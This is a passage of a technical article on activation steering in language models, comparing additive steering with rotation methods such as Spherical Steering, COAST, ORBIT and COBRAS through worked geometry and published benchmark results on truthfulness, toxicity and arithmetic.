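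With a fixed coefficient, the angle an activation turns also depends on its norm. At a starting angle of 90 degrees, a coefficient of 50 turns an activation of norm 90 by 29 degrees and one of norm 110 by 24 degrees. Norms in most Llama and Qwen models vary by about as much as these two, so the effect is modest. But a first token with a norm of 31,000, 310 times the ordinary norm of 100, would turn by less than a tenth of a degree.

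### The coefficient for a chosen concept score

Instead of fixing the coefficient, we can fix the concept score that every token should reach. Let c = cos θ be the score before steering and γ = cos θ′ the target. Solving the formula for θ′ gives α = r(sin θ / tan θ′ − cos θ), which Aparin and Gaintseva write in terms of the scores:

α = r (γ√(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c)

The table applies this to an activation with a norm of 100 and a concept score of 0.1.

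| Target concept score | Angle to the concept direction | Coefficient | Norm after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60° | 47 | 115 |
| 0.7 | 46° | 88 | 139 |
| 0.9 | 26° | 195 | 228 |
| 0.99 | 8° | 688 | 705 |

If a token's activation already scores above the target, the coefficient is negative. For example, an activation with a score of 0.6 and a target of 0.5 gets a coefficient of −0.14r. Steering towards a concept can therefore reduce it in the tokens that express it most. Adding the same positive multiple of the steering vector to every token never reduces the concept.

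Aparin and Gaintseva compared this token-by-token matching with fixed coefficients that gave the same average score. Matching brought every token's score almost exactly to the target, while fixed coefficients left the scores widely spread. A fixed coefficient was also harder to find for Gemma-2-9B, where the search had to cover a much wider range.

The coefficients in the table grow without limit as the target approaches 1, because addition never brings the activation all the way to the concept direction. Adding a multiple of s doesn't change the part of the activation at right angles to s, which has length r sin θ. A larger α makes this part a smaller share of the total but cannot remove it, so the activation gets closer to the North Pole without reaching it. Negative coefficients move it towards the South Pole, which it doesn't reach either. Vu and Nguyen count this as a limitation of addition,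 since a rotation can go all the way round the circle.

It isn't clear that going past the target would be useful in this plane. An activation that crosses the Pole comes down the opposite meridian. At 30 degrees past the Pole, it has the same concept score as at 30 degrees before it, but v has become −v, so the rest of the activation is reversed. Going past the target makes more sense in a plane chosen differently, as in Vu and Nguyen's own method.

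### What happens at very large coefficients

On a sphere, a very large coefficient should move every activation close to the same point. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove the corresponding result for a whole transformer in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*. If a researcher adds the steering vector at every token position and keeps increasing the coefficient, the model's next-token scores approach those it would produce if the final activation were the steering vector itself, whatever the prompt.

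They also analysed a simplified model without normalisation, in which increasing the coefficient keeps widening the gaps between scores until nearly all the probability is on the tokens that the steering vector favours most. In a transformer, the final normalisation stops the gaps from growing, so the probabilities settle at fixed values.

Experiments on eleven language models were consistent with this. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured the loss on a million tokens of web text and found that it rose as the coefficient moved away from zero in either direction, then levelled off. At a coefficient of 200, the most likely next tokens under steering for joy included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". The model's predictions no longer reflect the prompt at that point, so the plateau doesn't show that strong steering is safe.

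### Where the equivalence stops

If steering an activation by addition and by rotation gives it the same direction, the next block receives the same normalised vector in both cases and computes the same output. If we steer after the last block, only the final normalisation and the unembedding remain, so the model's predictions are the same too.

At any earlier layer, the activation's norm matters because the skip path carries the stream around the block without normalising it, and the block's output is then added to it. In the slerp example with r = 100, the rotated activation has norm 100 and the other has norm 112. If the block's output has length 20 and is at right angles to both, it turns the rotated activation by 11.3 degrees and the longer one by 10.1, so the next block receives slightly different inputs in the two cases.

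The gap is larger under strong steering. In the table above, adding enough of the steering vector to reach a concept score of 0.9 left the activation with a norm of 228, and the same output would turn that activation by only 5 degrees. Later layers can therefore turn it less, whether they would have strengthened the steering or undone it.

The blocks can't compensate by writing longer outputs for longer activations, because normalisation removes the activation's length from their input. Figliolia and Millidge note that a block can match its output to the typical norm at its layer but not to the norm of a particular token. Their own network multiplies each block's output by the norm of the residual stream. In such a network, addition and rotation would give the same direction at every later layer, and the extra length would affect only how confident the predictions are.

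Addition keeps the original activation intact, while rotation shrinks it to keep the total length fixed. If the activation starts at a right angle to the steering vector, rotating it by 27 degrees toward that vector shrinks the original part to 89% of its length. This could upset later blocks that cancel what earlier ones wrote. Suppose one coordinate holds a massive activation of 1,000, which a late block removes by adding −1,000. If the steering vector doesn't involve that coordinate and the late block's output doesn't change, rotation would shrink the 1,000 to 891 and leave −109 after the late block. With addition, the two values would still cancel. Aparin and Gaintseva found that some extra length can help a strongly steered model write fluently.

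### How steering spreads through later layers

The added vector stays in the residual stream, but its share of the total shrinks as the stream grows. In GPT-2 XL, where norms grow almost fourfold over 30 layers, a vector that turned an activation by 26.6 degrees at the start would account for only 7.6 degrees at the end. Most of a lasting effect probably comes from the blocks in between, whose outputs change because their inputs have changed.

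To test how far back blocks in GPT-2 XL depend on earlier outputs, a researcher let each block read only what the most recent layers had written, and varied the number of layers. The effective layer horizon is the smallest number that leaves the model's behaviour essentially unchanged. With very few layers, the loss was almost 9, compared with 3.14 for the normal model. The loss fell fastest as the number increased from about 10 to 25, then slowly approached the normal value.

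If this holds for steering vectors, a vector added early has to influence the outputs of the next couple of dozen layers, since later blocks make little use of what remains of it. But the experiment exaggerates the pattern somewhat. A horizon of 25 doesn't restrict the first 25 of the model's 48 layers, so longer horizons would have lowered the loss in any case.

Adding v at one layer changes the input to every later block, and the MLPs and normalisation layers process the changed input non-linearly. Later activations therefore don't just shift by v, even though the residual stream is a sum. Each is a sum of new outputs, and no simple function of v gives its difference from the old sum. The computer scientist John Hewitt explains this in his note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* and concludes that researchers should judge additive methods by their results rather than justify them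 by the architecture. The same applies to rotation, because the rotated activation passes through the same non-linear blocks.

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors that improve mathematical reasoning, one layer at a time. They compared the steered and unsteered activations of Qwen2.5-Math-7B at every later layer. One layer after the steered layer, the change in each token's activation had a cosine of at least 0.8 with the average change. The cosine fell over the following layers but stayed above 0.3, and it rose again near the last layer.

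The choice of steering layer made fairly little difference by the end of the network. The average changes from steering at any two layers before the last had a cosine similarity of at least 0.75. So although the blocks transform a steering vector as it passes through, they do so in similar ways for different tokens. These vectors were trained, however, and a difference of means might behave less consistently.

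### Steering before or after a normalisation layer

Everything so far assumes that the researcher steers the residual stream itself, before normalisation. A researcher can also steer the normalised copy that goes into a block. This directly affects only that block, because the residual stream bypasses the block unchanged. Vu and Nguyen steer the normalised copy before every attention block and every MLP.

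When steering is applied after normalisation, addition and rotation affect even the next block differently, because nothing removes the difference in length. In attention, a 12% longer input makes the queries and keys 12% longer, unless the model normalises them separately. The dot product between two steered tokens then grows by about 26%, which can make attention more concentrated. Rotation has a clearer advantage here because it keeps the input at a length the block received in training.

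The learned gains don't affect the equivalence for steering before normalisation, because two activations with the same direction still have the same direction after the gains stretch them. But the gains can greatly change the size of the turn that the block receives. For example, adding 50 along the third coordinate to the activation (100, 0, 0) turns it by 26.6 degrees in the stream. The toy gains (2, 1, 0.5) double the first coordinate and halve the third, so the block receives a turn of only 7.1 degrees. Adding 50 along the first coordinate to (0, 0, 100) also turns the activation by 26.6 degrees in the stream, but the block receives a turn of 63.4 degrees.

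A steering vector computed from the residual stream therefore needs to be multiplied by the gains to represent the same direction after normalisation. Vu and Nguyen avoid this problem by computing their directions from normalised activations.

Sinii and colleagues found that a normalisation layer can also make steering less effective in practice. Their vectors for layers 23 and 24 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved the model less than those for neighbouring layers. They traced the problem to the normalisation layer at the input of layer 25, which the vectors pass through.

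## How do steering methods that rotate activations work?

Rotation methods turn an activation towards a chosen direction and keep its norm. Keeping the norm makes little difference to the next block, because normalisation would discard any extra length. The six methods below differ from additive steering mainly because some rotate in a different plane, some choose a separate angle for each token, and most have a gate, which is a rule that determines which tokens to steer and sometimes how strongly.

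### Householder pseudo-rotation: a mirror and a learned angle

*Householder Pseudo-Rotation* (Pham and Nguyen, 2024) is the earliest of the six. Pham and Nguyen noticed that activations in the same layer have similar norms. They argued that a large steering vector would disrupt this, and that a small one might not change the model's behaviour enough.

Pham and Nguyen's method trains two small models for every layer it edits. One is a linear probe that separates desirable from undesirable activations, with no offset, so its boundary passes through the origin. The other is a four-layer neural network that takes an activation and outputs an angle between 0 and 180 degrees. The training data pairs each question with a correct answer and an incorrect one. The network learns to predict the angle between an incorrect answer's activation and the matching activation from the correct answer, and to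 predict zero for activations from correct answers. The method edits the five layers where the probe is most accurate.

When the language model runs, the probe classifies each activation, and those on the desirable side pass through unchanged. The method reflects the others in the probe's boundary, as if it were a mirror. For an activation a and probe weights w, the reflection is

a′ = a − 2 (w·a / ‖w‖²) w

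This formula, the Householder transformation, keeps the norm and reverses the sign of w·a, so an activation on the undesirable side always moves to the desirable side. But an activation close to the boundary hardly moves; for example, one that starts 91 degrees from w ends at 89 degrees.

The angle network corrects this by predicting how far to rotate the activation. The method then uses slerp to rotate a toward a′ by that angle, which can take it past a′. For example, an activation 100 degrees from w has its reflection at 80 degrees. If the network predicts a turn of 35 degrees, the activation ends up 65 degrees from w.

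Since a′ equals a plus a multiple of w, it stays in the plane of a and w, as it would if w were added as a steering vector. So compared with adding the probe's weights, the method introduces a learned steering strength for each token and a gate that turns steering on or off.

A probe without an offset can get the same effect from the activations' shared mean. In the earlier example of anisotropy, every activation had a component of 8 along this mean, so adding −0.25 times the mean direction to w lowers every output by 2. The drawback is that w then points partly along the shared mean, so the reflection also changes the component that all the activations have in common.

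### Angular Steering: one plane for the whole model

Angular Steering doesn't train any networks. Vu and Nguyen compute a difference-of-means direction at every normalisation layer, which gives 64 candidates for a model with 32 layers. They choose the candidate with the highest average cosine similarity to the others and use it throughout the model as the first axis, b₁, of the rotation plane. They then run principal component analysis on all the candidates to find the direction along which they vary most. The part of that direction at right angles to b₁ becomes the second axis, b₂. The plane therefore contains the concept direction and the main way it changes from layer to layer.

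Steering sets the activation's angle within this plane. If proj(h) is the part of the activation h that lies in the plane, and p is the length of that part, the steered activation is

h′ = h − proj(h) + p (cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂)

When the target angle θ is 0 degrees, the part of the activation in the plane points along the concept direction, and at 180 degrees it points the opposite way. The rest of the activation stays the same.

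Vu and Nguyen decided against using the plane spanned by the activation h and the concept direction, as addition does, because that plane differs for every token, takes longer to compute, and may contain other strong features of the text.

They tried the method on emotions as well as on refusal. When they asked a model how it was feeling, it replied "nothing left to feel anymore. just numb." at 0 degrees. Its answer was melancholic at 50 degrees and content at 100, and at 230 it said it was "absolutely fabulous and full of joy". They also steered its responses to a set of general instructions in steps of 10 degrees, and had another language model rate how happy the responses were. The ratings rose gradually up to 140 degrees, stayed high until at least 180, and fell sharply between 290 and 310. Changing the angle therefore adjusts how happy the responses sound, but the size of the effect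 depends on the starting angle.

A large rotation within the plane may turn the whole activation only slightly. Suppose an activation has norm 10 and its part in the plane has length 3. Half a turn within the plane rotates the whole activation by about 35 degrees, and no rotation within the plane can raise its concept score above 0.3. Nguyen and colleagues criticise Angular Steering because this limit means it can't always reach a chosen concept score.

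The adaptive variant rotates an activation only if its component along b₁ is positive. This suits a researcher who wants to reduce a trait, because it doesn't change the activations of tokens that don't express the trait. To make a model's sad output happier this way, the researcher would have to choose a b₁ that points towards sadness.

Angular Steering rotates the normalised copy of the activations that goes into each block. The gains have already stretched the sphere into an ellipsoid, so a rotation generally moves points off it and can give the block an abnormal input, even though the norm stays constant. With the toy gains (2, 1, 0.5), rotating (3.5, 0, 0) by 90 degrees could produce (0, 0, 3.5), which is four times as far from the origin as any unsteered activation in that direction could be. Rotating before the gains are applied would avoid this.

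### Spherical Steering: slerp with a gate

In *Spherical Steering*, You, Deng and Chen (2026) return to rotating in the plane of the activation and the concept direction. To steer towards truthfulness, they run the model on questions followed by correct or incorrect answers and record the activation at the last token. They subtract the mean activation for incorrect answers from the mean for correct ones and rescale the result to length 1. This gives the truthful direction s, and they treat −s as the direction of hallucination. Slerp then moves each generated token's activation a fraction t of the way towards s. The paper's lay summary for the machine learning conference ICML 2026 compares this to turning a compass needle without changing its length.

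The gate sets t separately for each token, using the token's concept score c. The formula comes from two von Mises-Fisher clusters, one centred on s and the other on −s. The probabilities that the activation belongs to each are

P₊ = e^(κc) / (e^(κc) + e^(−κc)) and P₋ = 1 − P₊

The difference between them measures how far the activation leans towards hallucination:

δ = P₋ − P₊ = −tanh(κc)

The fraction is then

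t = 0 if δ ≤ β

t = α (δ − β) / (1 − β) if δ > β

The threshold β determines which tokens to steer, and α is the largest fraction of the way any token can move. The concentration κ controls how quickly the steering strengthens as c falls. You et al. suggest fixing κ at about 20 and tuning β and α.

### One activation through Spherical Steering

For example, an activation with norm 100 and a concept score of −0.05 starts 92.9 degrees from the truthful direction. The parameters in this example are κ = 20, α = 0.8 and β = 0.3.

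1. Since κc = −1, the probabilities are P₊ = 0.12 and P₋ = 0.88, so δ = 0.76.
2. This is above the threshold of 0.3, so t = 0.8 × (0.76 − 0.3) / 0.7 = 0.53.
3. Slerp turns the activation by 53% of 92.9 degrees, or 49 degrees, which leaves it 43.9 degrees from the truthful direction.
4. The steered activation is 0.69h + 75.6s. It has a norm of 100 and a concept score of 0.72.

To produce the same direction by addition, we would need a steering vector of length 109, longer than the activation itself, and the norm would rise to 144.

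The table repeats the calculation for tokens with other concept scores.

| Concept score before | δ | Fraction t | Turn | Concept score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.76 | 0 | 0° | 0.05 |
| 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 0° | 0.00 |
| −0.02 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 8° | 0.13 |
| −0.05 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 49° | 0.72 |
| −0.10 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 73° | 0.92 |
| −0.20 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 81° | 0.94 |

The gate acts almost like a switch. As the concept score falls from −0.02 to −0.10, a change of less than 5 degrees in the starting angle, the rotation grows from 8 degrees to 73. The gate also reverses the order of the tokens, so those that started furthest from the truthful direction end up nearest to it. Slerp with the same fraction for every token would have preserved the order.

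### Where the gate puts its threshold

The gate steers a token only if its concept score is below −artanh(β)/κ. With κ = 20 and β = 0.3, that threshold is −0.015, or 91 degrees from the truthful direction. With β = −0.05, which You and colleagues use in another experiment, the threshold is almost zero. So if the truthful direction is the North Pole, the gate steers roughly those tokens that lie in the southern hemisphere.

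Because the gate measures the cosine from the origin, a shared mean can distort its result. In an earlier example, the mean raised every concept score, so texts expressing a concept scored 0.3 and the others 0.1. With β = 0.3, the gate would steer none of them.

Lowering β would not help much. A threshold halfway between the groups, at 0.2, requires β = −0.9993. The gate would then steer the texts that scored 0.1, but move them less than 2% of the way to the concept direction, even with α = 1. You et al. consider κ less important than the other settings because it doesn't change how the gate ranks activations. It would matter here, because with κ = 5 and the same threshold, these texts would move 17% of the way. A simpler remedy is to subtract 0.2 from every concept score before applying the gate.

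A threshold near zero may still suit some concepts. Vu and Nguyen found that in Qwen2.5-7B, activations for harmful and harmless requests had average components of opposite sign along the refusal direction at the same layer.

The shared mean also affects where rotation takes an activation. *Steering Geometry* (2026) applies Spherical Steering to human values and again treats the exact opposite of each value's direction as the contrary pole. Neither pole has to be near any real examples. The texts that scored 0.3 are still 73 degrees from the concept direction. Rotating an activation all the way to the pole would take it well past them, to the same point as every other fully rotated activation.

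### COAST: moving along a parallel

Many points on the sphere have the same concept score. On a globe with the concept at the North Pole, a score of 0.8 corresponds to the parallel at 53 degrees north, and steering could move an activation to any point on it. Slerp moves it to the nearest one, due north of the start. COAST (collateral-damage minimising activation steering), the method by Nguyen and colleagues mentioned earlier, instead moves it to the point that disturbs other features least.

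Let u be the activation's direction, s the concept direction and γ the target concept score. COAST looks for the x that minimises

(x − u)ᵀ Σ (x − u), subject to ‖x‖ = 1 and s·x = γ

The matrix Σ determines the penalty for a change in each direction. Ideally it would reflect how much each feature matters, but nobody has a complete list of a model's features. Nguyen and colleagues considered using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many candidate features, but that would mean training one for every layer and ignoring features that tend to occur together. Instead, they compute Σ by averaging the products of pairs of activation coordinates over a sample of text, without centring the activations first.

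The algorithm starts at the slerp solution. It calculates which direction along the parallel would reduce the cost fastest, takes a small step that way, and repeats. Every step follows the parallel exactly, so the concept score stays at γ. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to the best point on the parallel if the steps are small enough. There is also an exact solution, but it takes much longer to compute.

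For example, suppose an activation lies on the Equator at 45 degrees east, with coordinates (0.71, 0.71, 0), and changing the first coordinate does ten times as much damage as changing the second. Slerp to a concept score of 0.8 gives (0.42, 0.42, 0.8). COAST gives about (0.56, 0.21, 0.8), at 20 degrees east. It keeps more of the first coordinate and less of the second, which roughly halves the damage from changing these two coordinates. This least damaging rotation turns the activation by 57 degrees, while slerp, the shortest rotation, turns it by 53.

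### ORBIT: several attributes at once

A researcher who wants answers that are both concise and expert can add two steering vectors, but the vectors can interfere with each other. In one layer of Llama-3.2-3B, Ghasemi and colleagues found a cosine of −0.45 between the directions for "concise" and "expert". If both vectors have length 1, their sum moves the activation by only 0.55 along each direction. The vectors can also have very different lengths. Among five personality traits, the longest vector in one layer was 2.8 times as long as the shortest. If the "concise" vector were 2.8 times as long as the "expert" one, adding both would make the answer less expert.

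ORBIT, their method, replaces the sum with a single rotation:

1. For each attribute k, it takes the difference-of-means direction bₖ and a second axis, the main direction in which the differences between paired examples vary.
2. It combines the axes of all the attributes into one subspace, with at most two dimensions per attribute.
3. For each token, it computes a gate gₖ = max(0, −h·bₖ), which is zero for attributes that the activation already leans towards.
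4. It adds up the directions bₖ, each multiplied by its gate, to get a target direction.
5. It points the activation's part within the subspace along the target, keeping the length of that part, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

The researcher suppresses an attribute by reversing the sign of its direction. With only one attribute, ORBIT becomes Angular Steering with a target angle of 0 degrees, although it gates in the opposite way to Angular Steering's adaptive variant. Both methods act on the normalised copy before every attention block and MLP.

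Ghasemi and colleagues describe the gate as steering more strongly the more an activation opposes an attribute. That holds for the mixture of attributes, but for a single attribute the strength cancels out when the method rescales the target, so an activation with a component of −0.01 along the attribute gets the same full alignment as one with −3.

When steering toward several attributes, rotation mostly corrects the one the token lacks most. Suppose a token has components of −3 along "concise" and −1 along "expert", its projection onto the subspace has length 4, and the cosine between the two directions is −0.45. Rotation raises the components to 3.8 and −0.5, which leaves the token strongly concise but still slightly inexpert. ORBIT recomputes the gates before every block, so it can correct the "expert" component at the next one.

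Rotation only redirects the part of the activation that already lies in the subspace, so it has little effect when that part is short. ORBIT therefore has an optional boost, which adds a steering vector for each attribute after the rotation, scaled by that attribute's gate. With the boost, the method is partly additive and no longer keeps the activation's norm constant.

### COBRAS: a direction for each activation

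The methods described so far reduce their examples to a few directions. COBRAS, from *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, instead keeps the individual activations of the desired and undesired examples and steers each new activation based on the nearby examples.

The underlying model is a Schrödinger bridge. Imagine particles that start out distributed like the undesired activations and wander randomly over the sphere. If they end up distributed like the desired activations, which routes did they most plausibly take? With a finite number of examples, COBRAS approximates the answer by matching pairs. It makes a table with a row for each undesired example and a column for each desired one, and gives each pair a weight proportional to

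exp(−d² / 2ε)

where d is the length of the arc between the two examples and ε controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. The Sinkhorn algorithm then rescales the rows and columns in turn until every row has the same total and so does every column. Suppose two undesired examples each have 80% of their weight on a nearby desired example and 20% on a distant one. Sinkhorn multiplies the first column by 0.625 and the second by 2.5, so that each desired example receives half of the total. These multipliers prevent the method from ignoring isolated examples.

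COBRAS steers an activation toward desired examples and away from undesired ones. It takes a weighted average of the directions along the sphere toward the desired examples and subtracts a similar average for the undesired ones. Nearby examples get the most weight, and the weights also depend on the Sinkhorn multipliers.

This helps only if the populations have a complicated shape. In a limiting case, COBRAS steers in the direction in which the log ratio of the desired density to the undesired density rises fastest. For two von Mises-Fisher clusters, that log ratio is a weighted sum of the coordinates, so it always rises fastest along the great circle towards one fixed direction. COBRAS would then steer in much the same way as slerp.

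The activation moves in K steps, and the method recomputes the direction after each one. The length of a step is

Δ = (T / K) · P₋ · g · θ₀

Here T sets the overall strength and θ₀ is the activation's initial angle to the difference-of-means direction. P₋ is the same probability as in Spherical Steering, so it also depends on a cosine measured from the origin. But COBRAS has no threshold, and an activation at 90 degrees still gets half strength.

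The support gate g reduces steering on prompts that don't resemble the examples. A researcher who fits COBRAS on questions about common misconceptions probably doesn't want it to interfere with arithmetic, but an arithmetic prompt could easily have a negative cosine. The method therefore computes how close the last prompt token is to both sets of examples and compares the result with held-out prompts of the intended kind. If r is the share of those prompts that are closer to the examples than the new one, then

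g = min(1, (1 − r) / (1 − q))

With q = 0.9, a prompt further away than 95% of the reference prompts gets half strength, and one further away than all of them gets none. COBRAS computes g once per prompt and uses it for every token of the answer.

For the activation in the worked example, P₋ was 0.88 and θ₀ was 92.9 degrees. With T = 1, K = 4 and g = 0.5, COBRAS would move the activation in four steps of about 10 degrees each.

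The paper also offers a simpler gate for use with other steering methods, based on the distance to the nearest undesired examples.

### The six methods compared

Each of these methods changes several things at once. If one outperforms plain addition, the improvement could come from its gate, its doses or its choice of direction, all of which could also be used with addition.

| Method | Norm kept? | Dose set per token? | Gate? | Direction | What must be trained or fitted |
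|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Householder pseudo-rotation | Yes | Yes, by a network | On/off, from a probe | Fixed for each layer | A probe and an angle network for each edited layer |
| Angular Steering | Yes | No, one target angle for all | On/off, in the adaptive variant only | Fixed for the whole model | No training; a plane computed from examples |
| Spherical Steering | Yes | Yes, by the gate | Graded, from the concept score | Fixed for each layer | No training; a difference of means |
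| COAST | Yes | The turn varies, to reach one target score | None in the core algorithm | Fixed target, but the route depends on the activation | No training; the matrix Σ, estimated from text |
| ORBIT | Yes, without the boost | Yes | One for each attribute | Depends on which attributes the activation lacks | No training; a subspace computed from examples |
| COBRAS | Yes | Yes | Graded, from the concept score and the prompt | Depends on the activation | No network; Sinkhorn multipliers and reference prompts |

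## Does rotation steer better than addition?

Rotation does not reliably steer better than addition. Spherical Steering clearly beat addition in its own paper, but in a later comparison on four models it beat addition on one, tied on one and lost on two. When both methods steer every activation to the same concept score, addition leaves the model more fluent at high strength. Most of the differences between published methods seem to come from how far they turn each token's activation, which tokens and prompts they leave unsteered, and how much they were tuned.

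### The best result for rotation

You et al. compared Spherical Steering, which combines slerp with a gate, to Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) on TruthfulQA. For the multiple-choice version, which checks whether a model gives true answers a higher probability than false ones, they averaged three scores. In the open-ended version, the model writes its own answers, and two other language models judge whether each one is truthful and whether it is informative. You et al. multiplied the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, because a model that declined to comment on anything would get a perfect score for truthfulness.

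| Model and method | Multiple choice | Truthful | Informative | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, unsteered | 38.2% | 82.3% | 58.6% | 48.2% |
| Llama with CAA | 40.5% | 84.6% | 58.7% | 49.7% |
| Llama with Spherical Steering | 53.2% | 82.1% | 66.6% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, unsteered | 39.2% | 83.7% | 88.9% | 74.4% |
| Qwen with CAA | 43.2% | 99.0% | 68.6% | 68.0% |
| Qwen with Spherical Steering | 51.6% | 88.0% | 88.4% | 77.8% |

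On Llama, rotation beat CAA by almost 13 points on multiple choice and by 5 points on the open-ended product. On Qwen, CAA made 99% of the answers truthful, but many of them were uninformative. The prompt included an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless certain, and CAA seems to have made that reply more common. For example, when asked which great investments carry no risk, the model steered with CAA replied that it had no comment, while the rotated model explained that every investment carries some risk.

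You and colleagues also tried five other multiple-choice tests on Llama. On 100 questions from COPA, a test of cause and effect, rotation scored 95% and CAA 84%. On StoryCloze, which asks for the more sensible ending to a story, rotation scored 89% and CAA 79%. Rotation was ahead by less than 1.5 points on the other three, which test general knowledge, common sense and reading.

Their explanation is that rotation does less damage. Steering pushes all tokens' activations towards one direction, which makes them more alike. You et al. steered Llama at ten strengths with each method and measured this effect with the effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions the activations span. When both methods had lowered the effective rank by about 50, Llama was 8 to 10 points more accurate on multiple choice with rotation than with addition.

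I doubt that rotation explains this gap. If an activation starts nearly perpendicular to the concept direction, slerp and a fixed steering vector can turn it by almost the same amount, so the two methods should have similar effects on the effective rank and the answers. The gate is a more likely cause. You et al. report disabling it for this test by setting the threshold β to 0.999, but in their formula that value steers only tokens with a concept score below −0.19. They probably meant −0.999. Even with that value and their usual κ of 20, the formula turns a token with a score of −0.05 by 88% of the maximum fraction and a token with a score of 0.05 by only 12%, while addition gave every token the same vector.

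### The same methods on four base models

*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, the paper that introduced COBRAS, compares CAA and Spherical Steering on models without instruction tuning. The table gives the share of TruthfulQA answers that were both truthful and informative, and the perplexity of text from a separate task, steering the models away from toxic language. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model, here GPT-2 XL, predicts a text, and fluent text usually has a low value.

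| Model | Truthful and informative: unsteered | CAA | Spherical Steering | Perplexity: unsteered | CAA | Spherical Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 29.1% | 37.9% | 37.7% | 15.4 | 75.6 | 21.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 36.9% | 63.2% | 60.8% | 18.5 | 18.9 | 21.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.0% | 61.0% | 63.5% | 18.6 | 19.6 | 23.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.8% | 67.7% | 61.4% | 22.2 | 28.2 | 68.5 |

The TruthfulQA results varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1 to 2 points, so only the difference on Qwen is large, and there Spherical Steering did worse than no steering. On all four models, rotation produced more truthful answers than CAA but fewer informative ones. On Llama, for example, 87% of the answers were truthful and 76% informative with rotation, compared with 68% and 93% with CAA. This pattern suggests that rotation was simply steering more strongly.

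The strength of steering also explains some of the differences in perplexity. On Falcon, CAA produced very unusual text but cut the toxicity score from 0.26 to 0.08, compared with 0.15 for rotation. On Mistral and Llama, rotation removed more toxicity than CAA but had slightly higher perplexity. Qwen was the only model on which one method did worse on both measures. Rotation more than tripled the perplexity there and left slightly more toxicity than CAA.

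Both papers tested the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, so we can compare their results directly. You et al. found that CAA raised the open-ended score from 36.2% to 39.0%, while rotation raised it to 54.0%. In the COBRAS experiments, CAA raised it by 18 points and rotation by 20.5. The papers combine truthfulness and informativeness slightly differently, but multiplying the COBRAS averages would still give 63% for CAA and 66% for rotation. Rotation's advantage was therefore only about 3 points in the COBRAS experiments, compared with 15 in You et al., mostly because CAA worked much better in the COBRAS experiments.

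Tuning is the most plausible reason the two papers disagree. You and colleagues report tuning every method, but the second paper shows that CAA can do far better on this model than it did in their experiments. The COBRAS team used the best of several CAA strengths for each model. For Spherical Steering, they seem to have used the published settings, which You and colleagues had chosen for Llama and Qwen models, mainly instruction-tuned ones. So each paper may have underestimated a different method.

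Settings can easily affect scores as much as the choice between rotation and addition does. When You and colleagues rotated activations at two layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct instead of one, the open-ended score rose from 52% to 74%, a gain over four times the difference between rotation and CAA in their main comparison. With four or five layers, the score fell to about 70%, and multiple-choice accuracy fell below its single-layer value.

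The best strength also depends on the test. When You et al. raised the maximum fraction α from 0.4 to 1.0 on the base Llama model, the share of truthful answers rose from 49% to 97%, but the share of informative ones fell from 97% to 12%. The open-ended score was highest at α = 0.5, while the strictest multiple-choice score kept rising up to 1.0. A comparison that reported only multiple choice would have favoured α = 1.0, even though few of the model's open-ended answers were informative at that setting.

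*Steering Geometry* compares the methods by how well the changes they make for 20 human values match a psychological theory, which places compatible values close together on a circle and conflicting values on opposite sides. For each value, it averages the difference between steered and unsteered activations, then measures how closely the similarities between these averages follow the theory. The rank correlation was 0.46 for CAA and 0.40 for Spherical Steering in the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, and 0.24 and 0.20 in the instruction-tuned version.

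These small differences are weak evidence about the effect of rotation. Both methods compute their direction from a difference of means, so the direction for each value should be the same. CAA adds that direction unchanged, while the average change under Spherical Steering also depends on the gate and on where each activation started. With only 190 pairs of values, a correlation of 0.46 is also hard to distinguish from one of 0.40.

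### What gates contribute

You et al. tested their gate by comparing the gated method with a version that rotated every token by the same fraction. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this ungated rotation still beat the additive methods on multiple choice. But its open-ended score fell sharply once the fraction passed 0.6, even though rotation keeps the norm constant. The gated version remained stable even at 1.0 because it left some tokens unrotated.

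The gate in Spherical Steering can't detect prompts on unrelated topics, so COBRAS adds its simpler gate, based on distance to the undesired examples, to several methods. It builds the steering from TruthfulQA and also tests Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Method | TruthfulQA without shared gate | TruthfulQA with shared gate | GSM8K without shared gate | GSM8K with shared gate |
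|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 61.0% | 58.6% | 15.8% | 48.9% |
| Spherical Steering | 63.5% | 61.7% | 1.0% | 47.3% |
| COBRAS | 68.1% | 63.6% | 1.3% | 47.7% |

The unsteered model solved 48.7% of the problems. Without the shared gate, steering towards truthfulness severely reduced its arithmetic accuracy under all three methods, and rotation reduced it the most. Spherical Steering also lowered accuracy on MMLU from 61.6% to 45.5%, while CAA lowered it only to 59.8%. With the shared gate, all three methods scored close to the unsteered model on both tests, and Spherical Steering still scored about 3 points higher than CAA on TruthfulQA.

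Rotation may have done more damage because the gate in Spherical Steering switches on abruptly, whereas a fixed steering vector has no such threshold. If many tokens in a mathematics problem lie just past a right angle, the method will rotate them a long way unnecessarily.

COBRAS, a rotation method, beat CAA, an addition method, by 2 to 7 points on TruthfulQA across the four models. But COBRAS also chooses a direction and a strength for each activation. To find out which parts mattered, the team changed them one at a time on Llama-3.1-8B, using the method's own support gate throughout.

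| Version of COBRAS | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 63.6% | 49.5% |
| Euclidean distances instead of arcs | 61.5% | 15.1% |
| Equal weights for all examples | 62.9% | 49.7% |
| Concept-score factor removed, same average step | 50.4% | 49.4% |
| Support gate removed | 67.6% | 0.6% |

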